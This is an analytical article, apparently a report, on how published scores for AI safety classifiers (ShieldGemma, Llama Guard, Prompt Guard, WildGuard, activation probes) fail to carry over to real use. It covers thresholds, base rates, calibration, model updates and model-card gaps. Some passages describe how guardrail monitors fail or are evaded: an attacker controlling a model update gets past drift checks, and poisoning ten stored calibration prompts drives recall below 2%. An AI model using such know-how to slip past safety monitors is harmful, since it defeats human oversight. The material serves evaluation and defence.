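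Neves and colleagues describe the Protect AI detector's F1 of 0.000 as its highest over a sweep of thresholds, but that can't be true of a full sweep. A full sweep includes the threshold at which the detector flags everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on this half-harmful set. The zero must come from a fixed threshold or an incomplete sweep. GuardNet, the classifier that Neves and colleagues built, reached 0.714 on the same set, at most 5 points more than the Protect AI detector would have reached in a full sweep. At the threshold that gave this score, GuardNet also flagged 53% of the harmless requests. Its AUC was higher, 0.747 against 0.600, so it ranks these requests better, but its advantage is much smaller than the F1 scores of 0.714 and 0.000 suggest.

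A fair test for memorisation would use newly written English injection prompts, mixed with harmless messages of similar length and style. If the Protect AI detector did much worse on the new injection prompts than on older ones of similar difficulty, memorisation or a learned shortcut would be a likely cause.

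## Do reported thresholds and probabilities carry over to real traffic?

Much of the gap between GuardNet and the Protect AI detector came from the choice of threshold, which also affects many other published scores. Developers can try every threshold on the test items and report the best result, but users have to choose one before the messages arrive and seldom have correct labels to adjust it with. Real traffic also tends to contain far fewer violations than test sets, so most of the messages a good classifier flags can be false positives.

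### Choosing a threshold in advance

ShieldGemma's published F1 scores are optimal F1s, calculated at the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test set. Choosing the threshold this way inflates the score only slightly when the test set has a few thousand items. The bigger problem is that the best threshold varies between test sets. ShieldGemma's results table covers four test sets and gives no thresholds, so one model's four scores may come from four different thresholds.

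The table shows how far the best threshold can move when only the share of violations among the messages changes. It gives F1 for the invented harassment classifier from the first section, assuming its recall and false positive rate at each threshold stay the same.

| Share of violations | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
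| 1% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The best threshold is 0.2 when 50% of messages are violations, 0.5 when 10% are, and 0.8 when 1% are. On traffic with 1% violations, the 0.2 threshold chosen on a half-harmful benchmark would give an F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.44 for the 0.8 threshold.

AU-PRC (area under the precision-recall curve) does not require choosing a threshold, but it also does not show how a classifier performs at any particular one. Part of the area comes from lenient thresholds that flag a fifth or more of all harmless messages, which few chatbot operators would accept. Two classifiers with the same AU-PRC can differ widely at the stricter thresholds that operators might use.

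### How common violations are

If a share π of messages are violations, and the classifier has recall *R* and false positive rate *f*, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to a classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages.

| Share of violations | Precision | F1 | Flags per 100,000 messages | Harmless messages among them |
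|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 92% | 0.85 | 35,750 | 2,950 |
| 7% | 55% | 0.65 | 10,250 | 4,650 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 5,750 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.03 | 5,075 | 4,995 |

The first row uses roughly the same share of violations as ShieldGemma's own test data. The second is close to the 7.1% that *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports as toxic among about 10,000 prompts sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. A public demo probably attracts people who want to provoke the chatbot, so the share for a bank's customer service could be much lower. With 1% violations, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.07% for its precision to return to 92%.

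The formula assumes that harmless messages are as hard to judge in real traffic as in the test set, but they may be easier. ShieldGemma's developers favoured test items that an earlier model classified with low confidence, so the false positive rate may be lower on everyday questions than on their test set.

The false-positive rate can also be far higher than expected, especially if the developers never measured it. The model card for *Opus Moderation 2*, a classifier from the little-known developer opus-research, reports 99% recall on 200 jailbreak prompts and warns that the test contained no harmless prompts. When the developer later added 400 long but legitimate prompts, the classifier flagged 49.5% of them at a threshold of 0.5. If both rates held in traffic where 1% of prompts were jailbreaks, only about 2% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

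### An F1 and an AU-PRC that contradict each other

ShieldGemma's results table gives OpenAI's hosted moderation classifier an optimal F1 of 0.254 and an AU-PRC of 0.588 on the ToxicChat prompts. Because of a mislabelled threshold, these figures can't both be right as described.

Suppose that the best F1 at any threshold really is *F* = 0.254. Then precision *p* and recall *r* must satisfy the following at every threshold:

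$$\frac{2pr}{p+r} \le F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{Fr}{2r-F} \quad\text{if } r > F/2$$

Precision also can't exceed 1, and this is the tighter limit until recall reaches *F*/(2 − *F*), or about 0.15. From there the ceiling falls steeply, to 0.17 at a recall of 0.5 and 0.15 at a recall of 1. The area under the whole ceiling is

$$\frac{F}{2-F} + \int_{F/(2-F)}^{1} \frac{Fr}{2r-F}\,dr \;=\; F + \frac{F^2}{2}\ln\frac{2-F}{F} \;\approx\; 0.32$$

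The AU-PRC in the table is almost twice that. Conversely, an AU-PRC of 0.588 requires a best F1 of at least about 0.46. The same limit applies if the testers computed AU-PRC as average precision, because that method uses the precision at the end of each recall step, where the ceiling is lowest.

The two figures come from different papers that treated the threshold differently. The caption in *ShieldGemma* cites the Llama Guard and Aegis papers for the other classifiers' results. Inan and colleagues reported the AU-PRC of 0.588 in the Llama Guard paper, using the highest of the service's category scores for each prompt and covering all thresholds. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) quotes that figure. Neither paper gives an F1 for the service on ToxicChat.

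The F1 of 0.254 almost certainly comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which the caption doesn't credit. The paper reports an F1 of 25.4% for OpenAI's service on ToxicChat. Its scores for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, GPT-4 and WildGuard on the two public datasets also match ShieldGemma's table to the last digit. Rao and colleagues used the yes-or-no label that OpenAI's service returns with its scores, so 0.254 is the F1 at a single threshold set by OpenAI, and the paper doesn't state its value.

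That threshold was very strict for ToxicChat. When Lin and colleagues tested the service's label in 2023, 84.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 11.7% of the toxic prompts, for an F1 of 0.206. With a threshold of 0.02, a version from January 2024 reached an F1 of 0.61.

The same service has a low F1 but a much better AU-PRC on two other test sets. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula above in both directions.

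| Test set | F1 | AU-PRC | Highest possible AU-PRC if this F1 were the best | Lowest possible best F1 given this AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.254 | 0.588 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard's own prompts | 0.389 | 0.764 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Aegis's own test set | 0.34 | 0.895 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The last two rows don't contradict each other, because neither paper describes its F1 as optimal. Inan and colleagues state that they used a threshold of 0.5. A user of the service could have done much better on all three sets by choosing a threshold for its scores instead of using its label.

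On chatbot prompts, OpenAI's service was only slightly behind the first Llama Guard by AU-PRC (0.588 against 0.626), but a reader of ShieldGemma's table would probably conclude that it was nearly useless. In June 2026, Google's model card still listed the service's row under the heading "Optimal F1".

The threshold also affects ShieldGemma 9B's reported lead over WildGuard, which averages 4.3 points of F1 over the two public datasets. ShieldGemma's F1 uses the best threshold for each dataset, whereas WildGuard's uses its one built-in verdict. The developers disclose that they report plain F1 for models with only yes-or-no output, but the lead is still weak evidence that ShieldGemma would do better at a threshold fixed in advance. Its larger lead over Llama Guard doesn't have this problem because it is measured in AU-PRC, which covers all thresholds for both models.

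### What a score of 0.9 means

A user without labelled messages might rely on the probabilities instead, and flag every message to which the classifier gives at least a 90% chance of breaking the policy. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 really are violations. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Pham and colleagues also used for agent logs. For *N* verdicts sorted by confidence into *M* groups, the formula is

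$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct verdicts in group *B<sub>m</sub>* and conf is their average confidence. Confidence refers to the verdict, so a violation score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Suppose 800 of 1,000 verdicts have a confidence of 95% but only 85% of them are correct, while the other 200 have a confidence of 65% and 65% are correct. The ECE is then 0.8 × 10 points, or 8%.

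*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine classifiers on 12 public datasets. The table gives results on user prompts for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Average ECE | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.8% (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.4% (Aegis) |
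| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 22.0% | 8.2% (ToxicChat) | 59.4% (HarmBench) |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% (OpenAI Moderation) | 68.1% (HarmBench) |

Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every classifier averaged above that on both prompts and responses. The variation between datasets is a bigger problem for users, because a low ECE on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low ECE on another. The first Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on the OpenAI Moderation set, where WildGuard had its highest. ECE on responses also depended on which chatbot wrote them. Llama Guard's was 10.5% for responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% for responses from Solar.

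Most of the confidence values for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were above 90%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. But overconfidence can't fully explain WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on prompts with jailbreak attacks, where its F1 was 92.8%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, since confidence never exceeds 100%. If both figures come from the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 35 points must come from groups of verdicts in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

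Some corrections don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Contextual calibration uses an input with no content to estimate the model's bias towards one answer, then removes that bias. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for responses and contextual calibration more useful for prompts. The formula for ShieldGemma's probabilities also includes a temperature, but the developers set it to 1 for their published results, which leaves the logits unchanged.

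Even perfect calibration on a test set would not survive a change in how common violations are. If the share of violations falls from π to π′ and the texts of each kind stay the same, the odds that a text with a given score is a violation change by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message breaks the policy. If the classifier was calibrated on data with 41% violations and real traffic contains 1%, the odds fall to about 0.13 to 1, and only 12% of messages with that score break the policy. A user who roughly knows both violation rates can apply this correction by hand.

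A low ECE on real traffic can hide the same error. Suppose the classifier with 80% recall and 5% false positives runs on traffic with 1% violations. It reports 90% confidence when it flags a message and 99% when it doesn't. Only 14% of its flags are correct, so its confidence in them is 76 points too high. Its ECE is only about 5%, because 94% of the messages are unflagged and it judges nearly all of those correctly, which is close to its stated 99% confidence.

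The classifiers in this study date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists in later ones. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had errors of 15% to 49% in Pham and colleagues' tests on agent logs and written rules.

### A threshold kept while the model changes

Instead of relying on probabilities, a user can collect harmless messages and set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether such a threshold still works after an update to the underlying language model. They used probes rather than guard models such as Llama Guard. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. A probe needs little extra computation because the chatbot's own model already produces the activations, but it depends on that model staying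 the same.

For each test, Shire and Kim trained a probe on the old version of a public model, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the new version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The table shows five of these comparisons. AUC measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

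| Update | Change in false positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct version | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base versions | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | × 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
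| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of these rates because it is an average over many random splits of the data.) If 1% of traffic were violations, precision would fall from 28% to 5%, even though the probe catches twice as many violations as before. The failure in the last row is more dangerous. After the update, the probe flagged almost no harmless prompts, which an operator might welcome, but it missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones.

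AUC barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. A check for drops in AUC therefore detected none of these failures. In a wider set of tests at different layers of the models, such a check detected 2% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A second check, which reran the stored harmless prompts and counted how many now exceeded the threshold, detected 94% of those cases and raised a false alarm in 11% of the others.

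The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but these totals overstate the risk of an ordinary upgrade. Nearly all the comparisons in the first phase involve turning a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, and the rate at least doubled in eight of those nine. The second phase has eight updates from one instruction-following version to another. The rate at least doubled in one of these, where the template around the prompt also changed, and fell by more than half in another. Shire and Kim caution that the phases also differ in data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

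Shire and Kim had written down 107 predictions in a private log. Of these, 69 held, 24 failed, 5 lacked support, 3 were refuted and 6 had no clear outcome. They had not predicted the sizes of the shifts in the table. They had expected the damage to grow with longer fine-tuning, but it was largest after the shortest run, which was 25 steps. They had also expected that no single attacker could evade both the AUC check and a check that estimates the false positive rate from stored harmless prompts, but an attacker who controlled the update evaded both for one of three harm categories. By their own count, they had overestimated an effect in at least 16 of the 24 failed predictions, which makes it less likely that they were looking for dramatic results.

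Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, without any new labels. At that rate, recall ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on the new model. But the stored prompts need protection, because when Shire and Kim replaced ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of violations.

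These results don't transfer directly to a separate guard model, because updating the chatbot doesn't change the guard's weights. The closest equivalent is moving from one Llama Guard release to the next while keeping the same threshold. Shire and Kim left those releases out of their main comparisons because Meta had changed the list of harms as well as the model. Users of a hosted service have less control, since its owner can replace the model at any time.

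### Quantised versions

Many people quantise a classifier before they first use it, storing its weights with fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Ollama's compressed ShieldGemma 2B is an example. Rounding the weights can shift the logits for "Yes" and "No", and this can change which texts cross a threshold even if their ranking stays the same. If rounding raised the "Yes" logit by half a unit relative to "No" for every text, AU-PRC would stay the same, but a message that scored 0.45 would now score 0.57 and cross a threshold of 0.5.

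No published test seems to set a threshold on a full guard model and then measure false positives and recall on its quantised version. The nearest evidence again concerns probes. Duan and Bakker and Louizos, whose studies Shire and Kim review, both include quantised models but mainly examine changes in AUC. Duan also records recall at fixed false positive rates, but this doesn't show how many harmless prompts a threshold set before quantisation would flag afterwards. Another study in the review tested pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. After two of every four weights were removed, a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts. Adjusting the probe's inputs to the pruned model's average activations recovered most of the lost recall.

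## Why do papers and model cards leave conditions out, and who reports the gaps?

The lack of tests on quantised guard models is a typical coverage gap. Most gaps have ordinary causes, such as a shortage of suitable test data. Under a widely cited 2018 proposal for model cards, developers should explain which relevant conditions they left out. The cards for several well-known classifiers still lack this explanation, and in some cases users found the problem first.

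### Why developers skip conditions

Public test sets often label each text only as safe or unsafe. ToxicChat has labels for toxicity and for attempts to manipulate the chatbot, but none for the individual policies a message breaks. OpenAI therefore couldn't have used it to test gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a multi-policy test on internal data and a ToxicChat test with one short, hand-written prompt. Missing labels don't explain every gap, since OpenAI's public moderation dataset marks eight categories of harm and OpenAI still published only a single F1 score for it.

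Comparisons with rivals cover even fewer conditions, because testers can only score an output that every classifier gives. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared more than a dozen models. WildGuard returns three judgements, some of NVIDIA's classifiers name categories of harm, and ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No". The testers reduced all of these to "safe" or "unsafe". They also left the slot for a chatbot's reply empty, although one of their three test sets has labels for replies.

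ShieldGemma needs a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote a single one covering weapons, fraud, self-harm, hate and harassment. This is close to the multi-policy prompts that Google advises against, so the result may understate how well the classifier can perform.

Developers also tend to test the use they trained for, partly because they can set aside some of their training data for the test. Meta's model card *Prompt Guard 86M* describes a small classifier from July 2024 that detects attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The card reports results on five sets of test texts. Two sets came from the same datasets as the training texts, and the classifier caught 99.9% and 99.5% of the attacks in them. On the other three it caught 97.5%, 91.5% and 71.4%. Meta published the lower figures too, and warned that the near-perfect ones don't reflect performance in new uses. The ShieldGemma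 paper doesn't have a similar comparison for the number of policies, because its developers used one policy per prompt in both training and testing.

Finally, the number of combinations grows quickly. Pham and colleagues' six dimensions, with three settings each, give 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. With 500 labelled texts for each, a developer would need 364,500 texts, 81 times as many as ShieldGemma's test set. But changing one dimension at a time from a standard set-up takes only 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 conditions, or 6,500 texts. This smaller test would give at least one result for every setting, though it could miss a classifier that handles Portuguese and long texts but fails on long Portuguese texts. The number of combinations is therefore a good reason to leave most of the 729 untested, but it doesn't justify never testing a second language or a second policy.

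A developer could also leave out a condition because the result was bad. Readers can't rule this out, because the model card would look the same as if the condition had never been tested. This seems unlikely for ShieldGemma, since Google's staff asked users for evidence on the condition they had not tested.

### What documentation norms ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. In the record's "Factors" section, developers list the "foreseeable salient factors for which model performance may vary" under "relevant factors" and explain how they identified them. Under "evaluation factors", they list the ones for which they report results. The section also includes the question, "If the relevant factors and evaluation factors are different, why?" A factor on the first list but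 not the second is a coverage gap, so a developer who answers this question discloses the gap.

The proposal includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. The evaluation covers only gender and age because, according to the card, the public smile dataset had no labels for the rest. The card also lists the lack of results for race and skin type under its caveats. A user with photographs taken in a dark room can tell from the card that nobody has tested the model under those conditions.

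The second sample card is for Perspective API's toxicity classifier, a forerunner of today's safety classifiers. Mitchell and colleagues followed their own scheme less closely here. The "Factors" entry lists only terms for frequently attacked groups and omits comment language and length, both foreseeable factors for a text classifier. They do warn that the synthetic test data "covers only a small set of very specific comments".

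Later templates don't always keep the question about missing factors. Under the *model_card* specification in AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, developers should leave a field empty if they cannot infer the information. This sensibly discourages padding, but a blank field could mean that the developers tested nothing, forgot the field or considered it irrelevant.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar request in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In *Measure*, part of the online guide to the framework, NIST asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits of its "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed" (Measure 2.5). If an organisation will not or cannot measure a risk, NIST suggests justifying the omission (Measure 1.1). It also suggests documenting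 the differences between the test setting and the place of use (Measure 2.3). NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

These items best fit an organisation that both tests and runs a system. When anyone can download a classifier, the developer knows the test conditions and the user knows the conditions of use, so neither can document the difference alone. One action under Measure 2.5, as listed in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, is to log the input whenever someone uses a system outside its range of validity. Google can't do this for a copy of ShieldGemma on somebody else's computer, so it has to rely on users to report how they use it, and users have to rely on the model card to know what counts as outside the range.

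Some recent work treats the existing formats as inadequate. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that the original model card guidance predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines a reporting format with a tool that continuously monitors how much developers publish about their evaluations. It is meant as a permissive standard, so a developer could presumably still omit the list of untested conditions.

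The cards of three well-known classifiers show how little the norms guarantee. Meta's card for the first Prompt Guard describes the test data but not the threshold behind the results. The card for its successor gives recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is more useful, but the benchmark is private. OpenAI's Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has no scores and links to the technical report instead. None of the three lists a specific condition that the developers expected users to encounter but did not test.

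### Harmless text that Prompt Guard flagged

Prompt Guard's users found a problem in much the same way as ShieldGemma's users, and at about the same time. The classifier labels text as benign, jailbreak or injection. The injection label is broader than the jailbreak label and covers any "out of place" command or instruction. Meta's model card recommends the injection label for third-party text, such as web pages and tool output, where instructions to an AI system don't belong. For user messages, it recommends only the jailbreak label.

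In August 2024, wagnew3 reported in *Model classifies everything as unsafe* that the model gave a short biography of a Canadian politician an injection score of 0.998. Others in the thread added a question about how clouds form and the sentence "Mark Zuckerberg is very clever". Another user then tried short forecasts and got the results below.

| Harmless text | Injection score |
|---|---|
| "Today's weather is expected to be sunny." | 0.001 |
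| "In London today, weather is expected to be sunny." | 0.088 |
| The same sentence without the full stop | 0.960 |
| "The temperature tomorrow will be around 29c." | 0.813 |
| "The traffic today will be light." | 0.958 |

Meta's staff answered that the injection label was not meant for conversation with users and would flag nearly all typical chatbot prompts. The card agrees, so the question about clouds reflects a misunderstanding rather than a gap in coverage. But the simplest sample code on the card checks a single line of text against all three labels, so people understandably tried it on chat messages.

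The explanation doesn't work for the forecasts. A weather or traffic report is the kind of text that an AI system gets from a tool, and it contains no instruction. Meta's staff also conceded that the biography was a false positive in either context. For detecting injections, the card gives a false positive rate of 0.8% on texts from the same datasets as the training texts and 1.0% on documents resembling those in a security benchmark. Users can't infer from either rate how often the classifier wrongly flags short, plain statements, and the thread has too few examples to estimate it.

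In a second thread, *Model is extremely sensitive to the word "ignore"*, the user mstachow reported that the model scored "I don't think he will ignore you" as an injection. Meta's staff gave the same explanation, said there were probably some false positives around this word, and advised users to retrain the model on their own data. The user thanked them and closed the thread.

Meta dropped the injection label in the next version in 2025. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that "in practice, we found this objective too broad to be useful". It also describes a new training method that reduces false positives on unfamiliar text. The change fits the complaints closely, but Meta doesn't mention the threads, and its own testing could have led to the same decision.

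The published improvement is large. On a private set of jailbreak attempts and harmless text, recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, while the AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. The old version's two figures together imply that it did much better at a slightly more lenient threshold. If *R*(*f*) is recall at false positive rate *f*, then

$$1 - \text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - R(f)\bigr)\,df = 0.013$$

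Recall was at most 21.2% over the first hundredth of this range, so that part accounts for at least 0.0079 of the total. That leaves about 0.005 for the rest of the range. Because recall can't fall as the threshold becomes more lenient, the old version must have caught at least 72% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 3%, even allowing for rounding. A user who could tolerate that rate would gain far less from the new version than the jump from 21.2% suggests.

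These figures also don't show whether Meta fixed the fault that users reported, because they measure jailbreak detection and the complaints were about the injection label. Meta publishes no false positive rate for short statements like those in the table. Removing the label ended the wrong injection verdicts but also took away a function that some users wanted.

The old card still recommends the injection label for third-party text. It gives the original scores and doesn't mention the forecasts. Hugging Face shows 897,744 downloads of the old version in one month, so many users may never see the change.

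Perspective API's developers were more open about an earlier case. Some users noticed that the first version of the toxicity classifier did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The developers reported this finding and described how they reduced the bias. The sample card by Mitchell and colleagues shows results for the first and fifth versions side by side, so readers can see how much the classifier improved.

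### Where users and testers report gaps

The main routes differ in the kind of gap they can reveal and in how a finding might get back to the card.

| Route | Can reveal | Tends to miss | Way back to the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion page beside the model | Uses the developers did not expect, soon after release | The size of the loss, and errors nobody notices | Staff may edit the card, and users can propose an edit |
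| Issue tracker for the software | Failures that others can reproduce from code | Much the same, since it also depends on users' reports | Developers must carry the finding over from another site |
| ROOST Model Community | Problems in real moderation work | Findings that members keep private | OpenAI promises to use feedback in later releases |
| Independent benchmark | The size of differences between classifiers | Uses for which there is no labelled data | Developers have to choose to cite it |

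Users report problems quickly on discussion pages, but they report false positives more often than missed violations. A flagged weather forecast is easy to notice, but nobody notices a missed threat until they read the message. Nearly all the examples in the Prompt Guard threads are harmless texts that the classifier flagged. A lack of complaints about missed violations is therefore poor evidence that a classifier catches them.

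Useful answers can also become hard to find, because a discussion that is closed once one user is satisfied may not appear in the list the next user sees. In December 2024, the discussion page for Google's *shieldgemma-9b* listed two open discussions, including the one about checking all policies at once, and put eight closed entries behind a separate link.

Anyone can propose a change to a card on Hugging Face. *Fix example code indentation* (Xenova) corrected the sample code for Prompt Guard and was merged the same day. Xenova works for Hugging Face, and the correction was unlikely to be disputed, but adding a sentence about poor performance would need the developer's agreement. Even routine edits can stall. *Fixing tutorial links* (betodepaola, 2025), proposed by a member of Meta's own staff, ran into conflicting changes.

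Prompt Guard's licence directs reports of problems to an issue tracker on GitHub. An issue tracker suits bugs that a developer can reproduce, and it usually records whether someone has dealt with them. A user who opens only the model's page would have to know already that the tracker exists.

ROOST, the non-profit that helped OpenAI write its user guide, runs a community in which moderation specialists share test results and feedback on open models. Its members are well placed to find gaps because they work with real posts and their own policies. OpenAI says it is "committed to incorporating user feedback" and to working with the community on future releases. This is a stronger commitment than a discussion page offers, but OpenAI doesn't mention corrections to the current card. The card includes no example of a change that came from the community. OpenAI's warning about combining policies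 is in the user guide, so someone who reads only the card won't see it.

Independent benchmarks, such as Kang and colleagues' comparison across subject areas, can measure problems that users only describe in the threads. *InjecGuard* offers both a benchmark for false alarms in prompt injection detectors and a detector meant to reduce them. The benchmark addresses the kind of error that Prompt Guard's users reported, but its makers have an interest in how their own detector compares with others.

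The Artificial Analysis benchmark also involves an interested party, because the company made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which supplied several of the classifiers. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it publishes all the prompts, so others can repeat most of the work. The choice of conditions could still favour some models. NVIDIA's classifiers ran with their own templates or ones that NVIDIA had written, whereas ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard depended on policies that the testers wrote. This difference follows from how the models work and need not reflect bias. But better policies might have raised the scores of ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

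The benchmark used 7,232 user messages and averaged F1 over three datasets. One dataset contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts, so the benchmark can show which classifiers flag too many harmless messages. Problems with replies, agent logs or several separate policies would not appear in the results. Artificial Analysis says it did not score replies, and lists conversations, tool use, images and users' own policies for future tests.

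### What a line about untested conditions would cost

Developers can reasonably object that they cannot test everything, and that a list of everything they did not test would be endless. They may also not know which uses will matter until people start asking. A short list of gaps could mislead readers if they thought it was complete or assumed that "not tested" meant "doesn't work".

Vague warnings do little to solve this. Meta wrote on the first Prompt Guard card that its numbers would not precisely match results on real traffic. That is true of every classifier, and it gave users no reason to expect problems with weather forecasts in particular. The smile detector's card is more helpful because it lists the missing factors.

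A developer can keep the list short by including only the conditions that the card's wording or sample code invites, and adding others when users ask about them. ShieldGemma's list would have included multi-policy prompts from the start, because of the phrase "a set of policies." Even without that phrase, the first discussion thread would have prompted their addition within about a month. Google's staff had already written the necessary sentence in their reply and could have added it to the card in minutes. The cost of testing is a good reason not to run a test, but it doesn't justify leaving the gap unstated.

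Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* shows how compact such information can be. Its table of benchmark results has columns for the version of the dataset, the threshold and the test software. A developer could add the untested conditions underneath. For an invented classifier called Larkspur 4B, which checks chat messages against a policy the user writes, the note might read:

> We tested Larkspur on English user messages of up to 300 words, with one policy per prompt, a threshold of 0.5 and full-precision weights. We did not test it with several policies in one prompt, on chatbot replies, in other languages or with quantised weights. We trained it on one policy at a time and expect lower accuracy with several, but have not measured the difference.

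The note separates what the developers expect from what they measured, so a user with four policies knows to make four calls or run a test first. People who never open the original card might also see the note, since other hosts sometimes copy a card's wording, as NVIDIA did with ShieldGemma's.

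## How can a user check whether a reported score holds in another use?

A note like Larkspur's leaves the user to test the conditions that the developers did not. Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot for teenagers and wants Larkspur to check each pupil's message in a single call against five policies: harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and cheating in exams. The developers tested only one policy per prompt. The company can compare the two setups on a test set within days, but it needs more time to learn how well the classifier works on real messages, because very few of them break a policy.

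### Listing the differences

The company starts by writing the published conditions beside its own.

| Condition | Larkspur's published tests | Homework chatbot | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies per prompt | One | Five | Yes |
| Policy wording | The developers' | The company's | Yes |
| Text | User messages | User messages | No |
| Length | Up to 300 words | Up to 2,000, since pupils paste in essays | Yes |
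| Language | English | English | No |
| Weights | Full precision | 4-bit | Yes |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Share of violations | 50% | Probably about 1% | Yes |

For the rows about the text, Pham and colleagues' six dimensions of input form make a good checklist.

Some differences are easier to remove than to test. The company can rent a larger machine to run the full-precision weights, or split essays into 300-word pieces, which requires extra calls. It can't change how rarely pupils break the rules, and that rarity alone will lower precision. The company should test the effect of the number of policies first, because the developers expect it to reduce accuracy.

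### Repeating one published result

Before changing anything, the company should run Larkspur under the published conditions and see whether it gets the published number. Otherwise a mistake in its own set-up could look like an effect of the new conditions.

The template is a common source of such mistakes. Young ran five classifiers with seven templates each. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy was 63.2% with its own template, 48.6% with a generic one and 69.3% with one made for Prompt Guard, whereas Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only 1.0 point. A wrong template can therefore raise or lower a score, so a result well above the published one also needs an explanation.

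Even with the right template, a guard model can score lower if the text is in the wrong slot. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on cases that might break laws or professional rules. In an earlier draft, each case was in the slot for the user's message. Moving it to the slot for the chatbot's reply raised the AUC of Llama Guard 3 by 0.060, WildGuard by 0.090 and Qwen3Guard by 0.023.

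Errors can also arise after the model has answered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that gave an explanation or repeated the list of options on 950 of 1,072 multiple-choice questions. The scoring program took the first option letter it found as the answer, which produced a 48-point gap between this model and its peers.

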